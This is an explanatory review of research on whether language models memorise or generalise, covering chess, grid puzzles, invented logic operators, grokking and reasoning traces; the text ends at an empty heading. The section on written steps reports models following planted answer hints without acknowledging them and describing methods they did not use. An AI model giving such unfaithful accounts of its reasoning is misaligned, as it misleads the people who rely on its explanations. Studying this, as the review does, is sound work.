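The arithmetic result is weak evidence of generalisation. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so there were few correct answers to explain. Wang and colleagues define distributional generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a model can score well on it by giving answers unrelated to the training text, including bad ones. The translation result is more convincing, because the larger models translated better and also produced more unseen phrase pairs.

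Simply counting related phrase pairs in the training text would have led to a different conclusion, because performance on all four benchmarks, including translation, rose with the number of pairs in all but the smallest models. Wang and colleagues accept that more relevant text could have improved either memorisation or generalisation. For translation, they favour generalisation and suggest that the models transferred skills between languages.

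In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions so that their phrases were either more or less common in the training text. OLMo 7B answered 36 per cent of the trivia questions correctly with common phrases and 30 per cent with rarer ones. A version trained to follow instructions answered 29 per cent with common phrases and 10 per cent with rarer ones. On GSM8K, the rarer phrases gave slightly higher scores, by at most 1.6 points. Changing the wording is closer to an experiment than counting is, but each task had only one prompt of each kind, so something other than the frequency of the phrases may have caused the differences.

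### Popular wording

A model may do better on a question because the question's wording is common, even if the answer is not in the training text. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, measured this with a popularity score for four open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They split each test item into overlapping runs of seven tokens and counted how often each run appeared in the model's training data. They then marked each run from 1 (the rarest tenth) to 10 (the most common tenth) and averaged the marks to get the item's score.

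In tasks with two options, the researchers compared the popularity of the right and wrong options. Models did better when the right option was relatively popular, by up to 20 per cent on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical objects. Popularity made little difference to scores on grammar tests.

The researchers then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from a dictionary database, which usually made the wording rarer. The table shows OLMo 7B's accuracy in per cent.

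| Task | Original words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a likely cause or effect | 85 | 65 |
| Everyday physical knowledge | 79 | 65 |
| Supplying the last word of a story | 71 | 54 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 69 | 62 |
| Agreement of subject and verb | 90 | 76 |
| Agreement of words such as "these" with a noun | 95 | 83 |

Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that models depend too much on familiar words, especially in tasks that need knowledge of the world. But the losses on the grammar tests are not much smaller. A plural subject takes a plural verb whether the noun is rare or common, so a model that had learned a fully general rule should have lost very little.

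Some synonyms may have made the sentences awkward or ungrammatical. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B check a sample of 50 items from each task, and it judged that about 95 per cent kept their meaning, but a sentence can keep its meaning and still read badly. People may also find rare synonyms harder, and without human scores on the same items we cannot tell how much of the drop in performance is specific to models.

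Word-for-word recall does not explain the results. The researchers gave each model the first half of every test item and measured how well it could reproduce the rest. They also used tests from privacy research that detect whether a text was in the training data. None of these measures predicted which answers would be right any better than assuming that every answer was right. The completion check in the riddle study did predict success, perhaps because famous riddles circulate in nearly fixed wording. Most questions have no such fixed wording, so a model can benefit from familiar phrases without having stored the question.

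### Tracing written reasoning token by token

In a long written solution, a model may follow rules in some steps and repeat memorised patterns in others, and one wrong number can make everything after it wrong. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored individual tokens in the reasoning of OLMo 2 13B, another open model with searchable training data.

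For each token, they took the 20 candidates that the model considered most likely at that point. They then checked whether the model's preferences matched the training frequencies in three ways:

- how often each candidate follows the words just before it;
- how often it occurs together with important words in the question;
- how often it occurs together with important words in the model's earlier reasoning.

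Each comparison gives a rank correlation, and the highest of the three is the token's memorisation score. In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and it incorrectly wrote "appearing 5 times". The correlation with the preceding words was 0.81, because "appearing 5" is a common sequence, while the correlation with the question was 0.03. The model had apparently written a number that often follows "appearing" rather than the result of counting.

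Li and colleagues made less familiar versions of four tasks, including GSM8K, by using larger numbers, decimals, binary numbers or longer lists. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.0 to 25.6 per cent. These changes also make the calculations harder, so the fall does not measure memorisation. The memorisation scores of the reasoning steps are more informative. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on familiar inputs, but lower scores on unfamiliar ones.

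Favouring the most common continuation could produce both patterns, because that continuation is often correct in a familiar problem but more likely to be wrong in an unfamiliar one. A high score for a correct token is therefore little evidence of how the model reached it, since a model that calculated "2 + 2 = 4" would also give the most common continuation a high score.

Errors separate the two explanations better. In incorrect steps, the token with the highest score was the wrong one 31 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a token chosen at random. Depending on the task, the preceding words had the strongest influence on 44 to 67 per cent of the wrong tokens. These figures rely on another model to pick out the first faulty step and on GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in it. They show only that errors tend to follow common patterns, and most of the highest-scoring tokens were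 not errors.

Written reasoning can interfere with useful memory. When asked to capitalise well-known book titles, the model was right 87.5 per cent of the time if it answered at once, but only 26.7 per cent of the time if it reasoned step by step. Presumably, it could recall the capitalised titles, and the extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes.

### Common, unusual and random chess positions

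When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to estimate how familiar a task is to the model. Pleiss and colleagues did this with chess. The same opening positions occur in thousands of recorded games, but almost none of the roughly 10⁴³ possible positions have ever occurred in a game.

The researchers prepared three sets of 500 positions. The common positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the unusual positions, they started from the normal set-up, played ten random legal moves for each side, and discarded any position found in the database. For the random positions, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, following a few rules, such as keeping pawns off squares they could never occupy.

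Each model read a position in standard text notation and recommended a move. Stockfish, a chess engine, then calculated how much value the move lost compared with the best one, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). A move that loses less than 10 centipawns is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. Illegal moves counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum.

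| Model | Illegal moves (per cent): common | Unusual | Random | Average loss: common | Unusual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 82 | 96 | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 28 | 68 | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3 | 21 | 65 | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8 | 52 | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 17 | 72 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

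The models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows use start and target squares, and the other two rows use standard chess notation, but the pattern is the same in both notations. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

Every model did worst on the random positions. Even when the researchers ignored illegal moves, the GPT models without extended reasoning played these positions no better than a program picking legal moves at random. Progress between model generations was also slowest on them. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70 per cent on common positions but by only 6 per cent on random ones.

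#### Are random positions also harder?

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. A player who knows the rules might need more time in a strange position but should still make only legal moves.

However, the three sets do not test the same rules equally. A player in check, whose king is under attack, must deal with the attack at once, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. The side to move was in check in 54 per cent of the random positions, 3.4 per cent of the unusual ones and 0.4 per cent of the common ones. Depending on the model, positions with check account for 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal moves in the random set. Failing to respond to a check is still a failure to apply a rule, but only two of the 500 common positions contained a check, so the study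 cannot show that the models respond to checks better in familiar positions.

The comparison between common and unusual positions is fairer. Both sets have nearly all the pieces still on the board, and the unusual positions offer more legal moves, 31 on average against 26. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning nevertheless played illegal moves 21 per cent of the time in unusual positions, against 3 per cent in common ones. Checks are too rare in either set to explain the difference, which is probably due to familiarity. In a well-known opening, a model can recall a legal move without working out where the pieces are.

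Move quality is harder to interpret because finding a good move may take more calculation in a chaotic position, even for a player with no memory of any position. The chess program Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself and never saw human games, had average losses of between 4 and 54 centipawns on the three sets. However, its own games would also have made ordinary positions more familiar to it than random ones. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the positions, and they acknowledge that the decline in move quality may partly reflect difficulty.

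A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer also affected Claude's result. On random positions, 40 per cent of its answers reached the limit because it started reasoning in text instead of giving only the requested answer. Without these answers, its rate of illegal moves on random positions falls from 72 to 54 per cent, which is still far above its 2 per cent on common positions.

#### What extended reasoning changed

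With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the unusual positions. In random positions, it made illegal moves 0.9 per cent of the time without check and 21.9 per cent of the time with check. It also used more tokens in less familiar positions, averaging about 3,400 for common ones, 11,800 for unusual ones and 17,000 for random ones.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the average loss on random positions was about 16 times that on common ones with minimal reasoning and about 25 times with moderate reasoning. But the ratio grew because the loss on common positions became so small. By the figures in the table, the difference in average loss shrank from about 780 centipawns to about 280.

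They also found that each extra thousand tokens helped less in random positions, but this is to be expected if those positions need more calculation. Reasoning reduced the average loss by 77 per cent on common positions, 85 per cent on unusual ones and 65 per cent on random ones. If reasoning mainly helped the model retrieve known positions, the reduction should not have been largest on the unusual positions, which were absent from the database. GPT-5 made only legal moves in those positions, which suggests that it could apply the rules there when it had room to reason.

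### Practising one kind of problem

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of extra training they gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They generated mathematics problems from 40 templates and used reinforcement learning to train the model on 1,000 of them at a time. They then tested it on new problems of the same kind and on problems that differed from the training problems in one of three ways.

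| Change | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided figure |
| Combined | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, or the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Solved differently | Count the 5-letter words that can be made from 3 c's, 2 a's and 2 t's | Count the *n*-letter words that can be made from *n* − 1 copies each of c, a and b |

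The last problem shows what Sun and colleagues mean by a different method. In the practice problem, the solver can count the strings for each possible number of c's and add up the counts, but this becomes tedious for a general *n*. It is easier to start with all 3ⁿ strings of length *n* and subtract those that use more copies of a letter than are available. Only the three strings that repeat one letter *n* times do so, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

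Practice helped with somewhat harder problems, but how much depended on the subject. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30 per cent and rose by 61 points at the practised levels and 53 points at the next level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On finding greatest common divisors, accuracy at the third of five levels rose only from 6 to 10 per cent. At the fifth level it stayed at 3 per cent, even after practice on the first four.

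The model improved little on problems that combined two skills, even when it had improved at both separately. For example, training on the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials did not help it find greatest common divisors of polynomials. Sun and colleagues say that models fail to integrate skills they have mastered, but this example needs more than the two trained skills. The polynomials are *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 = (*x*³ − 1)(*x*² + 1) and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4 = (*x*² − 4)(*x*² + 1). Their common factor, *x*² + 1, has no real roots, so training on finding real roots does not cover finding this factor.

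Accuracy after practice was often zero on problems that needed a different method. The only clear improvement, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. Practice at finding the rank of a matrix, the number of its rows that are independent, raised accuracy by 56 points on the practised kind of problem but lowered it from 70 to 40 per cent on problems that needed another method. This resembles a conflict task in which the training itself created the competing habit.

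The model improved on problems it had not seen, so the practice must have taught a method and not just answers. The method worked mainly on problems similar to the practised ones, which Chollet would call local generalisation. The experiment controlled the extra practice but not the pretraining data. It also tested a small model in mid-2025, after narrow training, so it does not show how far the skills of larger models generalise.

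### Where rules and analogy give different words

Applying a rule and comparing with stored examples often produce the same answer. English speakers turn "selfish" into "selfishness", and they would also add -ness to a new adjective ending in -ish. They could be following a rule, or copying the pattern of the -ish adjectives they know, which all take -ness. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, looked for words on which the two methods give different answers.

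The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* describes a study of GPT-J, which EleutherAI developed in 2021. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count every relevant word in its training text. In that text, adjectives ending in -able mostly form nouns with -ity, and those ending in -ish always take -ness. Adjectives ending in -ive or -ous vary, as in "sensitivity" and "hyperactiveness".

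The researchers invented 200 adjectives that do not occur in the Pile, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns. They also fitted two much simpler programs to the word pairs in the Pile. One infers rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits, while the other stores all the words and chooses the ending used by similar ones. Each program had one version that counted each distinct word once and another that gave more weight to frequent words.

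For the invented word "pepulative", the rule program predicted -ity because it had learned a reliable rule for words ending in -tive. The analogy program that weighted words by frequency predicted -ness. "Pepulative" resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 times for "manipulativity". GPT-J also preferred -ness.

All the programs agreed on -able and -ish, so only the irregular endings could show differences between them. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each program made the same choice as GPT-J.

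| Ending | Rules, each word counted once | Rules, weighted by frequency | Analogy, each word counted once | Analogy, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 66 | 66 | 62 | 69 |
| -ous | 66 | 61 | 61 | 70 |

Analogy weighted by frequency matched GPT-J best. For -ive, however, its lead over the weighted rules was not statistically significant, so the evidence against rules comes mainly from -ous. The weighted analogy also matched only about 70 per cent of GPT-J's choices, while guessing between two endings would match about half. GPT-J may use a kind of analogy that also considers meaning, which neither program can do, or it may do something different from both.

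#### The frequency of a single word

For the regular endings, Hofmann and colleagues used a stricter test, based on how often each noun occurs in the Pile. They chose adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs there, and measured how much higher a probability GPT-J assigned to that noun than to the other. They then compared this difference between nouns that occur at most 10 times and nouns that occur more than 100 times. Words with the same ending need the same rule, so learning the rule from more examples should not favour the frequent words.

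GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns for every ending and with all 12 prompts. The effect was smallest for the most regular endings, where nearly all similar words support the same choice. The researchers conclude that GPT-J does not apply a rule to any of the endings.

The result shows that GPT-J stores information about individual words, including regular ones. This is evidence against theories in which a speaker stores only the exceptions and generates regular forms by rule each time. But a model could store the frequent words and still apply a rule to new ones. It is unclear whether GPT-J does this for adjectives ending in -ish, because a rule and an analogy both turn "friquish" into "friquishness".

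#### People and GPT-4

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The program that best predicted the majority choice used analogy but counted each word once, matching 76 per cent of the choices for -ive and 64 per cent for -ous. GPT-J matched 63 and 50 per cent, and GPT-4 matched only 44 and 40 per cent, less than expected from guessing.

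The researchers attribute the difference to people attending to how many different words follow a pattern, whereas the models depend more on how often each word occurs. For someone who counts different words, "manipulativeness" is one example however many times it appears. The speakers all came from a university community, and their vocabulary may have differed from the web text in the Pile. GPT-4's result is also less certain than GPT-J's, because GPT-4's training data is secret and the researchers could only prompt it to choose between nouns.

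## Evidence from how the answer was reached

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can still examine how it reached an answer. The answer alone does not show whether the method was sound. A pupil who reduces 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Another pupil might add 47 and 35 correctly in columns and then copy the result as 28. Marking only the answers would credit the first pupil and not the second, although only the second has a method that works on other problems.

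Researchers can look at the rule a model states and the working it writes. In open models, they can also inspect the network itself.

### Stating the rule with the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 coloured-grid puzzles and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. The puzzles come from ConceptARC, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but is easier and is built around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside. The models received the grids either as digits or as images.

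The researchers compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended and graded it as intended, as unintended but fitting all the examples, or as wrong. When four of them graded the same 192 rules independently, any two agreed about 85 per cent of the time.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them, and returning the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. These invented rows show how the two rules can give the same output for some inputs and different outputs for others.

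| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 3 1 6 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 6 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 4 6 | 4 | 6 |

Claude's rule gave the right answer to the real puzzle. But it depends on the order of the digits, which is meaningless because the digits are arbitrary labels for colours.

The next table shows, in per cent, how often each solver produced the right grid and which kind of rule accompanied the right grids. The models could run Python code. The human results come from an earlier study in which people saw images.

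| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| People, images | 73.0 | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

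With text inputs, o3 slightly outscored people, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. People gave the intended rule for 91 per cent of their correct grids, but this figure leaves out the 19 per cent of their rules that were missing or too unclear to grade. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the share would fall to 74 per cent, about the same as o3's. People probably relied on the intended ideas more often than o3, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

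Accuracy also exaggerates the difference between o3 and Claude. With text, o3's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher, yet both models stated the intended rule for about 57 per cent of the 480 puzzles, counting those they got wrong. Claude more often found the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid, and o3 more often produced the right grid using some other rule.

When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. The models often got the size of a grid or the position of a shape wrong, so they could not apply a rule that they had described correctly.

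An unintended rule fits the cases at hand but fails on others, like crossing out the sixes. It differs from a memorised answer because the model may have worked it out from the puzzle's own examples. The models may have used the order of the digits simply because they were given digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would do the same. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on these digit puzzles demonstrates humanlike abstraction.

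They also ran a preliminary test in which they replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "%". GPT-5.2 solved 77 and 81 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles in two runs with digits, but only 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 17. The researchers conclude that training on such puzzles had fitted the model to the digits. However, strings of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, which could explain part of the drop.

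### Right steps and a wrong answer

The Novel Operator Test shows the opposite case. Rao and colleagues gave logical operators invented names such as ZENT. A model receives a table defining the operator and a row of true-or-false values. It uses the operator to combine the first two values, then combines the result with the third, and so on.

On chains of seven steps, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one ended in "True", but the model's final answer was "False". Rao and colleagues showed Claude these steps in new conversations and asked for the value in the last step. Claude gave the correct value all 31 times, and GPT-4o did so 30 times.

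Claude clearly could apply the rules in these problems. Its mistakes all went from "True" to "False", so they were not random slips. In a second set of 300 problems, Claude made 34 such errors, and none when the prompt required it to look up every step in the table.

Claude got 10 of 50 ZENT problems wrong and none of those with XOR, the same operator under its usual name. From the scores alone, this would have looked like a problem with unfamiliar rules. The invented name may have contributed to the errors, but it did not prevent the model from applying the rule. Eight of the 31 errors involved the standard operator IF-THEN, so unfamiliarity cannot explain all of them.

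GPT-4o failed in a different way. On two-step chains with TARN, which gives "True" only when both values are false, it usually answered without working and was right 36 per cent of the time. On three-step chains it was right 98 per cent of the time, because the longer problems prompted it to write out its steps. The instructions had asked for only "True" or "False", which partly explains the short answers. In a repeat of the two-step test with 30 problems, asking for the steps raised accuracy from 33 to 100 per cent.

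It is harder to tell from a wrong answer which rule the model used in place of the right one. DREM gives "True" when two values are the same. Claude got 14 two-step DREM problems wrong, each time giving the answer that the familiar operator AND would have given. Rao and colleagues interpret this as Claude using a familiar operator in place of DREM. However, AND gives "False" for seven of the eight possible sets of values, so a model that simply tended to answer "False", as Claude did on longer chains, would make mostly the same errors.

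### Defining a concept and using it

A model may also state a rule correctly and fail to follow it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not fit the scheme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it did not. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

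"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers checked whether it could recognise examples, produce one of its own, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The models failed to produce a correct example 40 per cent of the time, and failed at editing equally often. The paper gives a failure rate of 0.55 for recognising examples, but that figure is doubled so that random guessing would score 1, and the models misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples.

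A correct definition is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model can recall definitions of well-known concepts from the web. Using the concept in a new case is better evidence. The study also makes a stronger claim, that no human would define a concept correctly and then misuse it as models do, so exams that work for people are invalid for models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students do memorise definitions and standard problems, and pass exams without deep understanding.

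Mancoridis and colleagues defend the comparison by giving examples of mistakes that they believe a person who understood the concept would not make. They did not give the tasks to people, so they cannot say how much larger the gap between explaining a concept and applying it is in models. People also show this gap. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an earlier finding that people who can explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often take 798 to be odd.

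Studdiford and Lupyan also asked 142 people and 46 models about everyday events. In one question, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Of the people, 79 per cent correctly answered "colder", but fewer than 1 per cent did when the coffee was replaced with a stew. Such changes also affected many models. The stew question is a doubtful example of misapplied knowledge, though, because people may reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. Across the main set of questions, people averaged 71 per cent, while GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent.

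Another test by Mancoridis and colleagues needs no comparison with humans. A model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate query whether what it wrote is an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which uses extended reasoning, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Many of GPT-4o's failures therefore came from applying a concept inconsistently rather than from a consistent misunderstanding of it.

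### From stored sums to a general procedure

In the early 2020s, researchers studied how networks move from storing answers to calculating them, using networks small enough to analyse in detail. The best-known task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. If they wrap around at 113, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on some of these sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training sums right but failed on the others. After thousands more passes through the training sums, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

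The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. Turning it by 60 marks and then by 70 leaves it at mark 17, so the wrapping takes care of itself. The network represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* sets the size of one step. It then combines two numbers with identities from trigonometry such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

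The network does this for several step sizes at once, which together single out the right answer. This procedure works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in its training data.

Because the researchers knew the procedure, they could measure the two mechanisms separately. They removed the rotations from the computation to see how well the network did from memory, and removed everything else to see how well it did with rotations alone. Training went through three phases.

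| Phase | Passes through the training sums | What changes inside | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network stores the training sums | Wrong |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation procedure develops and gradually takes over the training sums | Still mostly wrong |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The stored answers fade | Become right |

Weight decay, a part of training that keeps pushing the network's weights towards zero, drove the change. A single general procedure needs smaller weights than storing each answer separately, so weight decay favours that procedure once it works. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account for an even simpler network.

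During circuit formation, the model scored poorly on new sums even though it already contained the general procedure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this to interference from the stored answers, which masked the procedure's results. The score later rose suddenly, although the procedure had developed gradually. The score on the training sums was also misleading, because it stayed high while the mechanism behind it changed completely.

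This was a tiny network trained on thousands of repetitions of one task. Larger models do not necessarily learn such a clean procedure. Nikankin and colleagues looked for one in ordinary arithmetic and found a mixture of heuristics.

### A stored error on top of a general rule

In modular addition, the general procedure replaced the stored answers, but *Reason to Rote* describes networks that kept both. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. For example, one sum gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The wrong answers were random, so the network could reproduce them only by memorising them.

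Here the network applied the general rule before it reproduced the memorised answers. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in the training data, although it had never seen the correct answers. From about step 5,000, it began to give the memorised digits for those sums instead, while still adding new numbers correctly.

The researchers then read out a provisional answer from each of the network's four layers, which process the sum in sequence. On the memorised sums, the third layer gave the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised digit about 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The last layer gave the memorised digit almost every time. The network was therefore still partly computing the correct answer before replacing it with the memorised one.

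The network overrode the correct answer through small adjustments to neurons it already used for adding. One neuron had been active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, a range that includes 7,564, the true sum for one memorised problem. After memorisation, the neuron's activity for that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its general pattern remained. When the researchers restored the earlier activity of such neurons, the network lost many of its memorised errors and still added correctly.

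A second task gave more direct evidence that the stored errors depended on the rule. The network learned who mentored whom and who had a crush on whom, and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer by reasoning, it must first identify the mentor. Removing the mentor's identity from the network's internal signals made it worse even at reproducing memorised wrong answers, which do not require this step.

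These networks were also small and did not write out any reasoning. The researchers suggest that something similar could explain why small changes to a question often disrupt memorised answers in large models, since the general result is still available when recall fails.

#### Both explanations at once

A network can therefore both memorise and generalise, even while producing a single answer. Studdiford and Lupyan found a similar mixture in Gemma 4 12B, a much larger open model. Some of its components responded to the structure of a question, such as whether something was north or south of Ali, and others to its content, such as whether that thing was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content components made the model's answers less like people's than switching off the structure components did.

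It still makes sense to ask whether an answer depends on memory, but this means asking what would happen if the network or the question changed. Suppose a network has stored 47 + 35 = 82 and can also calculate it. It would still answer 82 if it lost either the stored sum or the ability to calculate, so there may be no single explanation of that answer. Testing it on a sum it has never seen would show whether the calculation works alone, and testing it on a sum stored with a wrong answer would show which mechanism determines the output when the two disagree.

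### When the written steps are not the cause

Only the company that runs a commercial model can inspect it in this way, so outside evaluators have to rely on what the model writes. But the steps it writes may not be how it reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for this. In one experiment, researchers put a suggested answer, such as "the answer is C", into the question. The models usually chose it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for the answer as if they had worked it out themselves.

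The steps a model gives can also make a mixture of heuristics look like a general rule. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the ordinary method of adding digits and carrying, but Anthropic found that it had used a mixture of heuristics instead.

In other cases the answer is correct even though the steps contain a mistake. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues note that models often do this in mathematics when they remember the right result. Claude's seven-step errors are the reverse, with correct working and a wrong answer. Rao and colleagues distinguish those errors from unfaithful reasoning because the working was correct, but something other than the working must explain a final "False" that contradicts it.

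Written steps are more reliable evidence of what a model can do than of why it gave a particular answer. A correct seven-step calculation with a newly defined operator shows that the model can apply the definition, whatever happens afterwards. Steps are also better evidence when the model needs them to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, but also that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. GPT-4o evidently needed its steps for TARN, because its accuracy fell sharply without them, but not for AND, which it answered correctly in a single word.

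Critics of the hint experiments argue that a model can use its reasoning without mentioning every influence on it, so the tests may exaggerate the problem. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes an attempt to check more directly, by comparing the written steps with readouts from inside the network as the reasoning proceeds. The comparison requires an open model.

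For the grid puzzles, Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model had produced, whether or not that grid was correct. The rule matched in more than 90 per cent of cases for every model. This rules out most careless or irrelevant explanations, but a model could still find the grid in some other way and then describe a rule that fits it. The rules were also not very stable. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times without code, a model's rule received the same grade in all three runs for only about 55 per cent of the puzzles.

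A stricter check is to change whatever was decisive according to the model's explanation and see whether the answer changes accordingly, as *Position* (2026) proposes for written reasoning in general. For the middle-colour puzzle, this would mean keeping the examples and testing Claude on a row such as 9 4 6. Claude should answer 6 if it sorts the digits, but may well answer 4 if sorting appears only in its explanation.

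## How the designs compare and what each result can show

Each way of changing a task rules out some explanations of a good score but not others. The table compares four kinds of test on five properties that affect how informative a result is.

| | Same-structure version | Changed-rule task | Structurally novel task | Conflict task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation it rules out | Recall of the original answer, but not a stored template | Recall of the usual answers, and templates with the usual rule built in | Recall of answers, and templates if the steps really are new | Success through the familiar answer |
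| How well it matches difficulty | Well, if people find both versions equally hard | Roughly, because the new rule often adds work | Poorly, because it has no familiar counterpart | Well, if the altered item is no harder than the original |
| What a failure leaves open | Larger numbers, awkward wording or chance | A misunderstood rule, or a missing side skill such as counting | An unfamiliar format, sheer length, or a harness that deletes earlier reasoning | A rule that the model has but did not apply, or a guess that the question contains a slip |
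| How long it stays fresh | Until the template enters the training data | Fairly long, if a program can keep making new rules | From years down to months, as developers learn the format | Until altered versions become familiar too |
| What it costs to build | Little with templates, more with items written by hand | Little | A lot for hand-made games, little for random grammars | Little to write, but people must check that only one answer is reasonable |

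Open problems rule out recall more firmly than any of these designs, but researchers can't make new ones to order.

Matching the difficulty of two sets of problems usually requires human scores. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) gives an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils. Models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones. The new problems might have been harder, or the old ones might have been in the training data. People scored higher in 2025, which points to contamination, though different pupils took part each year.

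### What a success and a failure are worth

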